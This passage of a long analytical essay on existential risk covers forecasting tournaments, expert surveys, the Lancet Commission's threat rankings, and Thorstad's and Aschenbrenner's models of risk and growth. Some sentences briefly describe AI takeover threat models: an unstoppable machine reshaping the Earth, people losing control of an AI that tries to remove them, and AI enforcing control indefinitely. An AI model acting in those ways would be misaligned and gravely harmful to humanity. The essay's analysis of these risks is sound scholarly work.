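Wording can make nearly as much difference. In a public survey run alongside the tournament, the median estimate of extinction was about 5 percent when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million, some 750,000 times lower, when they answered in odds. Part of the gap may be due to the different examples of probabilities given with each version. People answering in percentages may treat 1 percent as the lowest reasonable answer, while odds remind people of lotteries.

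An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thinks the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, since most of the specialists already had considered views and superforecasters should be more fluent with probabilities. That seems likely, but nobody knows how much less. The wording changed the public's estimate by a factor of 750,000, so even a much smaller effect could be large. If the same change of wording reduced the superforecasters' 1 percent by a factor of only 100, their estimate would be 1 in 10,000, below the softer bound on natural risk.

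Surveys of AI researchers show a smaller effect, but one that makes the answers inconsistent. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 percent. Other respondents estimated the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI, and their median was 10 percent. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. A survey of 2,778 researchers the following year produced the same two medians.

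These answers are also easy to misquote. Growiec and Prettner (2026) explain in *The Economics of p(doom)* that "p(doom)" typically means the probability of human extinction within this century. The AI Impacts questions also included outcomes in which people survive but are disempowered, and the two questions described here set no time limit.

### Who answers?

Only about 17 percent of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2022 replied, which could have distorted the result. Suppose 30 of 100 researchers put the risk at 10 percent and the other 70 put it at 0.1 percent. The median for all 100 is 0.1 percent. If 12 of the 30 reply and only 5 of the 70, the response rate is 17 percent and the median answer is 10 percent, which is a hundred times too high even if nobody lies or exaggerates.

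The tournament had the same selection bias that Bostrom suspected in people who write books on existential risk. About 42 percent of its experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long taken existential risk seriously. Only 9 percent of the superforecasters had. Also, 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. People who spend months debating the end of the world are probably more worried about it than their colleagues, so this selection most likely inflated the experts' estimates.

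Some biases work in other directions. The infectious-disease specialists Manheim interviewed refused to let him quote them because they feared that discussing such extreme events would hurt their reputations. One tournament participant, who put extinction from AI at 22 percent, suspected that others treated Ord's 10 percent as the extreme opinion and didn't want to go above it. The participants' background material included seven earlier estimates for AI, four of them exactly 5 percent. Seeing numbers like these may have led pessimists to lower their estimates and optimists to raise theirs.

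The way superforecasters are selected could also lower their estimates. They earn the title on short-range questions, where assuming no change often works very well, as the 2025 results showed. Selecting people who are rarely fooled by dramatic predictions may also favour those who are slow to recognise a real break with the past. Their underestimates of AI progress may be an example, though both groups made that mistake.

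Governments can't wait for these problems to be solved. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, points out that people who make decisions about complex dangers already rely on forecasts, even if they never state them. If they state an estimate, such as 1 percent, others can at least criticize it.

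Doubt about a forecast lowers the estimated risk less than one might expect. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that the true chance of extinction this century is practically zero, and gives the remaining 10 percent to the superforecasters' estimate. Their overall estimate is then 0.1 percent, the same as the softer bound on natural risk. They could deny that human activity is the greater danger only if they were even more certain that the superforecasters, the more sceptical group in the tournament, were far too pessimistic. The survey that asked for odds makes such certainty a little less unreasonable, though nobody has yet put the same question to superforecasters. Estimates of 6 percent, or Ord's 1 in 6, are much harder to defend, because that requires a positive reason to trust them over the lower ones, and the forecasting record so far doesn't provide one.

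## How does the argument decide what existential-risk research works on?

Even the superforecasters thought AI and nuclear war were more likely than natural causes to cause human extinction. To base a research programme on that comparison, one must also assume that people should study the biggest risks first. The founders of the field's two best-known institutes seem to have accepted something close to that assumption.

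Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Its early researchers worked on the ethics of human enhancement as well as on global catastrophes, so the argument from untested technologies never determined the whole agenda. Over time, they worked more on AI and engineered pandemics. Oxford closed the institute in April 2024, after years of friction with the philosophy faculty, which had stopped it from hiring or raising money since 2020.

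The philosopher Huw Price, Jaan Tallinn (one of the engineers behind Skype) and Martin Rees founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. In their founding statement, they warned that technology might soon create extinction-level dangers. Their examples were AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change, all of which come from human activity.

In their 2020 agenda for AI research, Critch and Krueger explicitly move from humanity's record of surviving natural dangers to the dangers people make. Most of the agenda examines the possible harms and benefits of 29 directions for technical AI research. But the record on natural dangers gives no reason to pick AI over viruses, so they need a separate argument for that choice. They argue that because human bodies survive only in a narrow range of physical conditions, a machine able to transform the Earth, and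 too powerful for anyone to stop, would probably leave it uninhabitable unless its makers had taken care to prevent this.

The contrast with nature justifies moving asteroids and supervolcanoes down the list, but it can't rank AI, designed viruses and nuclear weapons against each other, because none of them has a long record. To rank those, researchers need an estimate of the risk from each, and such estimates varied widely in the 2022 tournament.

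### Why size isn't enough

If physicists discovered that vacuum collapse had a 10 percent chance of destroying the planet this century, it would be the largest known risk, or close to it. But there would be no point in funding a programme to prevent it, because nobody could do anything about it.

Effective altruists usually allow for this by considering how tractable and how neglected a problem is, as well as how big. The charity 80,000 Hours, which advises people on their careers, has popularised a version that comes to roughly this:

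risk removed per extra dollar = size of the risk × tractability / money already spent

Tractability here is the percentage of the risk that a 1 percent increase in spending would remove. Imagine a 3 percent risk on which the world spends a billion dollars a year, and a 0.1 percent risk on which it spends a million. If they are equally tractable, an extra dollar removes about 33 times as much risk when it goes to the smaller one. (A problem may also be neglected because everyone who looked at it gave up, in which case its tractability is low.)

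Asteroids are the standard example of a small risk that was cheap to reduce. In 1998 NASA set out to find at least 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids a kilometre or more across. It reached that goal about twelve years later, after spending roughly $4 million a year, and astronomers have now found about 95 percent. None of those is on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years. The search lowered our estimate of the risk without changing any asteroid's path. If it had found one on a collision course, we might have had decades to deflect it.

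An asteroid at least 5 km across hits the Earth about once every 6 million years, which is a chance of 1 in 60,000 per century. If every such impact would kill everyone, ruling out 95 percent of them lowers the estimated risk of extinction by about 1 in 63,000. With eight billion people alive, that is an average of 127,000 lives for about 50 million dollars, or roughly 400 dollars each, not counting anyone born later.

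That is very cheap, but the same 50 million dollars would do just as much good against a 1 percent risk if it removed one part in 630 of it. Low cost can justify work on a small risk, as it did here, but work on a large risk needs only a little progress to be as worthwhile. However, nobody working on a technology that doesn't exist yet can tell whether the last 50 million dollars removed that much of the danger or none of it, whereas astronomers can count the asteroids they have found.

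Research can also be worth funding because its results would change what people do. This is the value of information, and it should be unusually high for untested technologies. Their short record leaves estimates dependent on the prior, so a single good measurement could change opinions far more than another decade of waiting. The Oak Ridge measurements of nitrogen fusion were this kind of research, though they came several years after the explosion they should have informed. This value has a limit, because a detailed account of how a virus could end humanity would also help somebody who wanted to make such a virus.

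### Speeding up defences and slowing down dangers

Bostrom's policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones dates from his 2002 paper, which called it "differential technological development".

Jonas Sandbrink and four colleagues developed the idea in *Differential technology development* (2022). They distinguish technologies that make a dangerous technology safer, technologies that defend against it, and substitutes that provide the same benefits without the danger. The weakened bacteria that biologists adopted after Asilomar made recombinant DNA safer. A universal vaccine would be a defence. If chemists can make mirror-image medicines without a living mirror cell, as the WHO expects, their method is a substitute that removes much of the reason for building the cell.

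Von Neumann would have doubted that any of this could work for long. He thought useful and harmful techniques were too close together to separate, and he expected any division between them to break down within about ten years. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, replies that even a few years could be valuable if AI is about to transform society, perhaps by making better defences possible. This seems right, but a ten-year delay is much more valuable if a defence is eight years away than if it is fifty years away, and usually nobody knows which.

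Governments and scientists have sometimes deliberately slowed research. In 2014 the United States paused funding for new experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause three years later with a new system of review. The call not to build mirror bacteria goes further because it has no end date. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

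Slowing everything down is harder to justify. Clancy describes two economic models in which inventors can work on ordinary technology or on safety. In the first, published by Charles Jones in 2016, people care more about survival as they grow richer, because extra income adds less to an already comfortable life. Spending in rich countries fits this pattern, with health taking a growing share of both research and consumption.

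In the second, by Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020), larger economies can be more dangerous, but faster growth may still lower the total risk because people can afford to be safe sooner. Suppose slow growth meant a hundred dangerous years at a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year, and fast growth meant forty at twice that rate. The total risk would be 9.5 percent with slow growth and 7.7 percent with fast growth. If fast growth meant sixty dangerous years instead of forty, its total would be 11.3 percent, higher than with slow growth.

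### Should science go faster?

Matt Clancy, a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked whether a philanthropist who speeds up science in general does more good than harm. He compares the actual world with one in which science stops for a year. The pause would leave people somewhat poorer and less healthy later on. It would also postpone, by a year, the start of a more dangerous period in which small groups could design viruses deadlier than any in nature. He puts that start at around 2038, based on the tournament's forecasts. The harm may come before the benefits, because a virus made in one advanced country would soon cross borders, while useful inventions spread slowly.

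He introduces the model with a parent who cares about one child and one future grandchild, each of whom can expect a lifetime's welfare of *U*. Let *d* be the chance per year that any one person dies from an engineered virus during the dangerous period. An extra year of danger costs 2*dU*, since if the child dies the grandchild is never born. The extra year of science raises the grandchild's welfare by a fraction *x* through higher income and *y* through longer life. The parent should be indifferent when 2*dU* = (*x* + *y*)*U*, which gives

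break-even *d* = (*x* + *y*) / 2

Clancy assumes that a year of science permanently raises incomes by 0.25 percent. He lets welfare rise with the logarithm of income and counts a healthy year at today's income as 2 units, so *x* is 0.0025/2, or 0.125 percent. Global life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by about 0.34 years annually. He attributes 56 percent of that rise to science, so *y* is about 0.26 percent. The break-even risk is then about 0.19 percent per year. His preferred version of the full model, which allows for population growth and long delays, lowers it to 0.12 percent.

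He then compares this with the tournament's forecasts, which he converts into yearly rates:

| Added risk per year once the dangerous period begins | Superforecasters | Biosecurity specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person dies from an engineered virus | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| An engineered virus causes extinction | 0.0002% | 0.0228% |
| Clancy's comparison with covid-19 deaths in 2021 | One more such year every 48 years | One more such year every 2.5 years |

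If extinction were impossible, the case for science would be easy to make. Even the specialists' figure for deaths is less than a third of the break-even level. Clancy thinks that level could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4 percent, and both forecasts are below that range. He also estimates that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year, so pausing science would forgo a great deal of good.

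The possibility of extinction changes the result, because the loss then includes everything that would have happened afterwards. If the future is worth as much as 100 years of the whole world's present welfare, and the risk is the specialists' 0.0228 percent, bringing the danger forward by a year means an expected loss of 0.0228 years of that welfare, or about eight days. In one version of the model, speeding up science stops being worthwhile at roughly this value of the future, so anyone who accepts the specialists' figures and values the future more highly should not want science to go faster.

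The superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk is about 140 times lower before rounding. If the threshold moves in proportion, their estimate would count against acceleration only if the future were worth at least about 14,000 years of present welfare.

Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. He calls the tournament the "gold standard" and thinks critics should have to justify any other figures. That is generous to the specialists' medians, which come from only 14 people, and the results so far give little reason to prefer either group's long-range forecasts. His analysis is useful because it shows that the decision depends on extinction, so arguing over ordinary pandemics, even very bad ones, would do little to change his mind about science.

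He assumes a 2 percent chance each year of a change so large that past trends stop being a guide, such as transformative AI or the collapse of civilisation. This works like a discount rate, so a benefit 34 years away counts half as much as one today. In the version without extinction, this discounting favours a pause because the harms come first and most of the benefits come later.

He also treats science as a single quantity that people can have more or less of. This suits his philanthropist, whose grants speed up every field at once, but not a laboratory choosing between vaccines and mirror cells. Science as a whole could be worth speeding up even if a few lines of work should be stopped completely.

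### Fragile systems

Clancy's model starts with a particular danger, as most existential-risk research does. Some researchers would start instead with whatever makes a society easy to wreck. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas borrow the distinction between hazard, exposure and vulnerability from the study of ordinary disasters. The hazard is the event itself, such as an earthquake. Exposure is who and what it can reach, and vulnerability is how badly they would suffer. A large earthquake in an empty desert is not a disaster, because no one is exposed to it.

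Ranking volcanic eruptions by size could lead researchers to study the wrong volcanoes. When Eyjafjallajökull erupted in Iceland in 2010, its ash closed much of Europe's airspace. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines was about a hundred times larger but did less damage to the world economy. *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions* (2021), by Lara Mani, Asaf Tzachor and Paul Cole, warns that moderate eruptions near busy shipping lanes or undersea cables could do more global harm than bigger ones elsewhere.

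One failure can also cause others. *No Place to Hide?*, a paper on which regions could best withstand a global catastrophe, describes how a severe pandemic might stop hospitals from working, leave too few people well enough to run essential services, break supply chains, and cause food shortages because farmers can't produce or deliver food. These later failures could kill many more people than the disease. An estimate for "engineered pandemics" based only on the virus would leave those deaths out.

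Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes respectively, made this part of a wider attack on the field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argue that the field's most influential approach sorts risks into arbitrary categories, neglects what other fields have learned about assessing risk, and mixes the study of extinction with an unusual view of what a good future is. They also worry that it encourages dangerous remedies, and Bostrom's illustration in which everyone wears a recording device is an obvious target of that criticism. They want a wider range of people to take part in deciding what to do.

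Defenders can point out that the field has studied vulnerability. In *The Precipice*, Ord discusses "risk factors", which raise existential risk but would not themselves end humanity. His main example is a war between great powers, which he thinks may add more to the total risk than most of the individual dangers he lists. Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues give response and survival as much attention as prevention in their three-stage model. Defenders can add that many remedies are specific to one danger. For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA makes it harder to build a virus but doesn't reduce the danger from missiles.

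These replies answer the charge of neglect better than the charge about method. Ord's total still comes from separate estimates for separate causes, and a single war might easily bring on several of them together. But the critics' approach is weaker when applied to extinction. Humans survived for most of 200,000 years without complex supply chains. If the chains all failed, billions might die, but the survivors would face conditions in some ways like those their ancestors lived through. Killing them too would take something that reaches people outside the system, such as a disease, a long winter or a deliberate attacker, so an explanation of extinction still has to include a hazard. Studying fragile systems therefore helps us understand collapse more than extinction.

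The critics' point also supports part of the original argument. A global food and electricity system is an untested technology, since humanity has relied on one for a few decades and nobody has seen what happens when much of it fails at once.

### The Lancet Commission

Public-health researchers have recently compared many of the same dangers in another way. In December 2022, the medical journal *The Lancet* announced a commission on threats to health in this century. IHME (2022), a health-statistics institute in Seattle whose director co-chairs the commission, listed pandemics, climate change, conflict, ageing populations, body weight and drug-resistant infections among the subjects the commission would examine, but didn't list AI. When the commissioners presented their report in Berlin on 11 October 2026, they thought only two threats could end the species, nuclear war followed by famine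 and the malicious use of AI.

Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, explains how the commissioners compared such different things. They counted years of healthy life lost to illness, disability and early death, and kept 17 threats that they expect to cost at least a billion such years each by 2100. Covid-19 cost about half a billion. They then estimated how much of each loss policy could still prevent, by taking the gap between the best and worst futures they considered plausible. Mixnews' *Ожирение, ядерная война и ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language news report, gives these results:

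| Threat | Preventable loss, 2025–2100 (billions of healthy years) |
|---|---|
| Obesity and related risks | 23.1 |
| Low education | 16.1 |
| Income inequality | 13.8 |
| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 |
| Nuclear conflict and famine | 9.35 |
| Warming of 4.4°C instead of about 1.8°C | 1.89 |

Obesity can rank above two threats that might kill everyone because a count that stops in 2100 leaves out everyone who would have lived later. That omission keeps extinction on the same scale as obesity, as a rough calculation shows. If ten billion people were alive in 2060 and all of them died, the world would lose about 400 billion years of life by 2100. Multiplying that by the 3 percent chance of extinction that the tournament's specialists gave to AI gives an expected loss of 12 billion years. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent gives about 1.5 billion. These are total expected losses, so they aren't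 strictly comparable with the table.

The commissioners had no better source than anyone else for the chance of extinction from AI, and Anderson reports that they took their figures from the 2022 tournament. He contrasts these figures with an estimate from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026, Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. His estimate is one person's judgement, but the tournament's figures were four years old, and both of its groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve.

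The evidence behind the table's rows is also very uneven. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* points out that the estimate for AI is theoretical, because no malicious use of AI has yet caused a global disaster, while decades of data support the estimate for obesity. For nuclear war, Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes the commission's count of 22 weapons accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. Such counts alone can't show how likely a war is.

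The label "malicious use" is misleading too. According to Common Dreams, the commission includes the possibility that people could lose control of an AI system that starts trying to remove them, which requires no malice from its users. The two risks need different remedies, because keeping a dangerous system away from terrorists doesn't keep it under its owners' control.

The commission left asteroids and supervolcanoes off its list. Anderson reports that it accepted that they could in theory cause extinction but judged them too unlikely to matter before 2100. Bostrom and Ord apply the same test to natural dangers. The commission kept natural pandemics on the list because they can take away billions of years of healthy life without coming close to causing extinction.

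Whether the table should guide spending is less clear. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* promised "A New Framework for Prioritizing Action", but NDTV's *India's Increasing Waistline* reports that the journal's editors warned against reading the results as a fixed order of priorities. The editors are right, because the figures leave out cost. Preventing the loss of 23 billion healthy years from obesity would mean changing how billions of people eat and move, whereas a treaty between a few governments might remove much of the danger from nuclear weapons, if they could be persuaded to sign.

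Another recent list includes the danger that the commission dropped. Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth’s Stability, New Report Warns* describes the *Global Catastrophic Risks Report 2026*, which covers climate change, the collapse of biodiversity, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decisions and near-Earth asteroids. The report acknowledges that these risks differ in probability and stresses how much harm each could do. Asteroids are by far the least likely of the five to cause a catastrophe this century, but they could still deserve some funding because astronomers know how to look for undiscovered ones.

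## Does a higher risk make reducing it more valuable?

The Lancet commissioners stopped counting in 2100. Bostrom's case for putting existential risk first depends on everyone who might live after that. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* he supposes, as a cautious assumption, that one billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years. If each of them lives for a century, that makes 10^16 future lives, or ten million billion. Lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 1 in 100 million, then saves an average of

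10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8

lives, or 100 million. The number would be far higher if he included people who might live on other planets or as computer programs.

Bostrom drew practical advice from sums like this. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* recounts that his earlier essay *Astronomical Waste* concluded that minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for anyone who adds up the happiness of all lives, present and future, and judges gambles by their average result. He later proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok for people who want to do good impartially, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. A follower of maxipok would choose raising the chance of an OK outcome from 80 to 81 percent over ending world poverty.

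Many people reject the ethics behind this, because they don't think anything is lost when someone who might have lived never exists. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, sets that objection aside in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He accepts Bostrom's way of counting lives but argues that reducing existential risk still may not have astronomical value, especially if the risk is high.

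### The value of one safer century

Thorstad starts with a simple model that Ord devised. Each century of human life has the same value, *v*, and humanity has the same chance, *r*, of going extinct in each. Every existential catastrophe in the model is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it. The chances of surviving each century multiply, so adding up all the centuries that humanity might survive gives

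value of the future = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)^2 + *v*(1 − *r*)^3 + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If *r* is 20 percent, the future is worth 4*v*, or four centuries like this one. If *r* is 0.1 percent, it is worth 999*v*.

Now suppose that a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later centuries as they were. It raises the chance of surviving this century by *fr*. Survival brings the value of this century plus the whole future after it, which is *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, or simply *v*/*r*. The policy is therefore worth

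*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

whatever *r* is. With *r* at 20 percent and *f* at 10 percent, the chance of survival rises from 80 to 82 percent, survival is worth 5*v*, and the gain is 0.02 × 5*v* = 0.1*v*. With *r* at 2 percent, the chance rises from 98 to 98.2 percent, survival is worth 50*v*, and the gain is again 0.1*v*. A higher risk means that the same policy removes more danger, but it also means there is less future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly.

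A gain of 0.1*v* is still very large, about 80 billion years of life with eight billion people alive, so the model gives no reason to ignore extinction. But tiny reductions in risk no longer have enormous value. Cutting this century's risk by one trillionth of its level would be worth less than one year of one person's life, and Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

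The case for thinking that a higher risk makes reducing it more valuable is even weaker if the policy removes a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fixed fraction of the risk. Removing 0.1 points is worth 0.005*v* when the risk is 20 percent, but 0.5*v* when the risk is 0.2 percent, because the future is on average a hundred times as long at the lower risk. Which comparison is fairer depends on whether it's harder to reduce the risk from 20 to 10 percent than from 2 to 1 percent, and nobody knows whether it is.

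The value of a century might also grow if later populations are larger or better off. Thorstad tries several rates of growth. In the table, "linear" means the tenth century from now is worth 10 times as much as this one, "quadratic" means 100 times as much, and "cubic" means 1,000 times as much. Cubic growth could happen if people spread through space in all directions, since the volume they occupied would grow with the cube of its radius.

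| Growth in value | Gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth, if risk is 20% per century | If risk is 2% | If risk is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Linear | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* |
| Quadratic | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* |
| Cubic | 60.5*v* | 73,505*v* | 75 million *v* |

The faster value grows, the more a high risk reduces the gain from lowering it. With cubic growth, though, even a pessimist's gain is large, at about 60 times the value of the present century. Thorstad answers that expansion on that scale would have to begin soon to help, and that forecasters expect the human population to shrink.

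Exponential growth is a bigger problem for the model. At 20 percent risk per century, the value of the future becomes infinite if each century is worth at least 25 percent more than the one before, which requires only about 0.22 percent annual growth. Thorstad replies that nothing grows like that forever. For example, income per person, growing at 2.1 percent a year from today's 12,000 dollars, would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries. He is right about income, and happiness doesn't rise in proportion to it. But his conclusion now depends on a claim about the very distant future, as Bostrom's does.

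If a policy cut the risk by a tenth in every century forever, the gain at 20 percent risk would be five-ninths of *v*. A permanent cut of 90 percent would be worth 45*v*, but it's hard to think of an institution founded now that would still be suppressing risks in a million years.

### If the danger is temporary

Suppose instead that the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.01 percent in every century after it. Survival is then worth *v*/0.0001, or 10,000*v*. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth still raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, so the gain is

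0.02 × 10,000*v* = 200*v*

This is 2,000 times the gain with constant risk, from the same policy in an equally dangerous century.

The hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the present period goes by the name "time of perils", a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's. Thorstad calculates how the gain depends on the length of that period and on the risk afterwards. His formula gives these results when the risk during the perils is 20 percent per century:

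| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 82*v* | 27*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

To explain why it matters so much how long the risk lasts, he imagines someone who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of the coming weekend but can expect a long and happy life after that. This person should try very hard to survive until Monday. Someone with the same daily risk for a whole year is almost certain to die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

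Pessimists can therefore conclude that reducing the risk has astronomical value only if the danger is brief and the safety afterwards is almost complete. The figure of 0.01 percent per century is Ord's estimate for all natural dangers together, so to reach it people would have to remove nearly every danger of their own making. Thorstad also notices a tension in expecting such safety, since pessimists think the risk is high because technology has become so powerful, and future technology will be more powerful still.

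Thorstad called the hypothesis "probably false" in an earlier version of the argument, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). The published paper makes the more cautious claim that the arguments for it are inconclusive. Thorstad argues only that preventing disasters is worth more if later centuries are safe, not that hopeful people are better at preventing them, though the headline of Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) might suggest this.

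### Wisdom and space

Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom, and Ord agrees. In *The Precipice*, he compares humanity to a young person and suggests that it may acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity, even if individual people change little.

Thorstad objects that neither writer explains why this growth should happen soon, or how it would reduce the risk so much. He uses unity as an example. If a country with a twentieth of the world's people went from caring only about its own citizens to acting for everyone, it would have 20 times as many people to care about. Reducing existential risk would then be at most 20 times as important to it, but the fall from 20 to 0.01 percent is 2,000-fold. This argument slightly underestimates the effect of unity, because countries that cooperate can do things that none of them could do alone,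 such as enforcing a ban everywhere. But Thorstad is right that a general hope for wiser people doesn't justify any particular estimate of the risk, let alone one as low as 0.01 percent.

Sagan also believed that every civilisation that survives must settle other planets. If humanity lived on five planets, and each had an independent 20 percent chance of destruction per century, the chance of losing all five in the same century would be about 0.03 percent. Asteroids and supervolcanoes would threaten each planet independently, but the dangers that worry pessimists most might not. If a hostile machine or deliberately spread virus had a 1 percent chance per century of reaching every settlement, the total risk could not fall below 1 percent, however many planets people lived on. With a risk of 1 percent afterwards, the gain in the table is at most 2*v*.

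Thorstad doubts that a superintelligent machine in control of the Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum discussion of his paper, one reader replies that Mars would be better protected from a pandemic than he allows. Settlers would live behind airlocks and monitor their air closely, and they would see people dying on Earth before an infected ship arrived. The reader also thinks each colony might found another every century, which would make about a million colonies in 2,000 years. Thorstad answers that the nearest star is more than four light years away, so even a few dozen settled worlds in that time would be a lot.

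The distance between stars would eventually protect people, because no catastrophe could spread faster than light, but the perils would have lasted many centuries by then. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) criticises Thorstad's treatment of the subject but shares part of his worry, and suspects that humanity won't last in the long run without "a real game-changer".

### Can wealth buy safety?

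Thorstad considers Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, in which faster growth can make people safe sooner, among the best arguments for the time of perils. Aschenbrenner divides the economy into one part that makes ordinary goods and another that makes people safer. If *C* is the output of ordinary goods and *H* the output of safety, the risk at any time is

risk = *δ* × *C*^*ε* / *H*^*β*

where *δ*, *ε* and *β* are constants. If *ε* and *β* are both 1, doubling ordinary output doubles the risk, and doubling safety output halves it. An economy that doubled the first and quadrupled the second would end up with half the risk. But if *ε* is 2, doubling ordinary output multiplies the risk by four, so quadrupling safety output would only keep the risk where it was.

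As people get richer, they care more about survival, so they should move workers and researchers into safety. The risk may therefore rise for a while and then fall towards zero. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some think pollution follows it as countries grow richer. In the abstract of his 2020 paper, Aschenbrenner suggests we may be living at the dangerous point where people are rich enough to build the means of their own destruction but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. He also says that, even with growth, an eventual catastrophe may be impossible to avoid if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and research produces less and less.

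Thorstad objects that pessimists mostly blame new technology, whereas in the model the risk comes from the quantity of goods. Pessimists don't think, for example, that buying more furniture makes a designed virus more likely. Technology improves both sectors in the model, so the mathematical results might not carry over if technology is the danger. Safety research can also be dangerous. Ord opposes work on deflecting asteroids because someone could use the same technique to steer one towards the Earth.

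The model also assumes that society spends the best possible amount on safety, but real governments have short election cycles and would like other countries to pay. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the argument, a commenter adds that countries afraid of being conquered will build dangerous weapons however rich they are. The nuclear arms race supports this, since the United States was the world's largest economy throughout it.

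Aschenbrenner later extended the work with the economist Philip Trammell. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that speeding up all technology usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, except when policy is very bad or speed itself creates danger. Faster progress makes safety affordable sooner and shortens the time people spend at each dangerous stage. A later version of the paper (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025) stresses that halting technological progress is not safe once a risky technology exists. If the world stopped inventing while facing a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe each year, it would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting another thousand years.

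How much speed helps depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from living with a technology, as with nuclear missiles on alert, getting past that stage sooner reduces the total risk. If it comes from the act of invention, as in Bostrom's urn, speed makes no difference by itself. A hundred independent inventions with a 0.1 percent risk each are equally dangerous whether they take fifty years or five hundred, though fifty years leaves less time to prepare for each one.

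Growth is therefore a reason to think the risk might fall and not to assume that stagnation is safer. But it doesn't show that the risk will fall as far as 0.01 percent, or within a century or two.

### AI that ends the danger

Advanced AI might put civilisation under the control of a single authority that could manage every other risk. Thorstad leaves this argument out of his paper because he thinks it raises too many difficult questions to settle there. The EA Forum's reference entry *Time of perils* lists the researcher Carl Shulman's reasons to expect the risk to fall. He suggests that AI that does what people want could protect them from AI that doesn't, and that AI police could enforce a treaty against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. His other reasons include cheap ways to detect and kill microbes, and local production that can recover when supply chains fail.

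This argument meets both of Thorstad's conditions better than the others. If such machines arrived this century, the period of high risk would be short, and a system that didn't tire and couldn't be voted out might keep the risk very low afterwards. One participant in the forum discussion thinks the AI argument is by far the strongest, though people organised in new ways might also build institutions that reliably correct their own mistakes.

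But AI is also the largest danger on Ord's list, so the technology that is supposed to end the perils may cause most of them. A police force that nobody could remove for billions of years might also be a permanent dystopia. Thorstad's model can't represent this possibility, because extinction is its only kind of catastrophe and a safe century is worth *v* even if the people living in it are miserable.

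### How sure do we need to be?

None of these arguments proves that the risk will fall. A contributor to the forum discussion, whose list is almost the same as Shulman's, replies that no proof is necessary. The contributor thinks that humanity is more than 50 percent likely to reach lasting safety, and that Thorstad would have to be over 99 percent sure that it won't.

We can check this with the earlier numbers. Suppose someone has credence *p* that the risk will fall from 20 to 0.01 percent after this century, and otherwise expects it to stay at 20 percent. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth

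*p* × 200*v* + (1 − *p*) × 0.1*v*

The gain is about 100*v* if *p* is 50 percent, 20*v* if it is 10 percent, and 2.1*v* if it is 1 percent. Even 2.1*v* is 21 times the gain with constant risk. The possibility of a time of perils accounts for most of the gain unless *p* is below about 1 in 2,000. Thorstad's objections to the particular arguments aren't strong enough to justify setting *p* that low.

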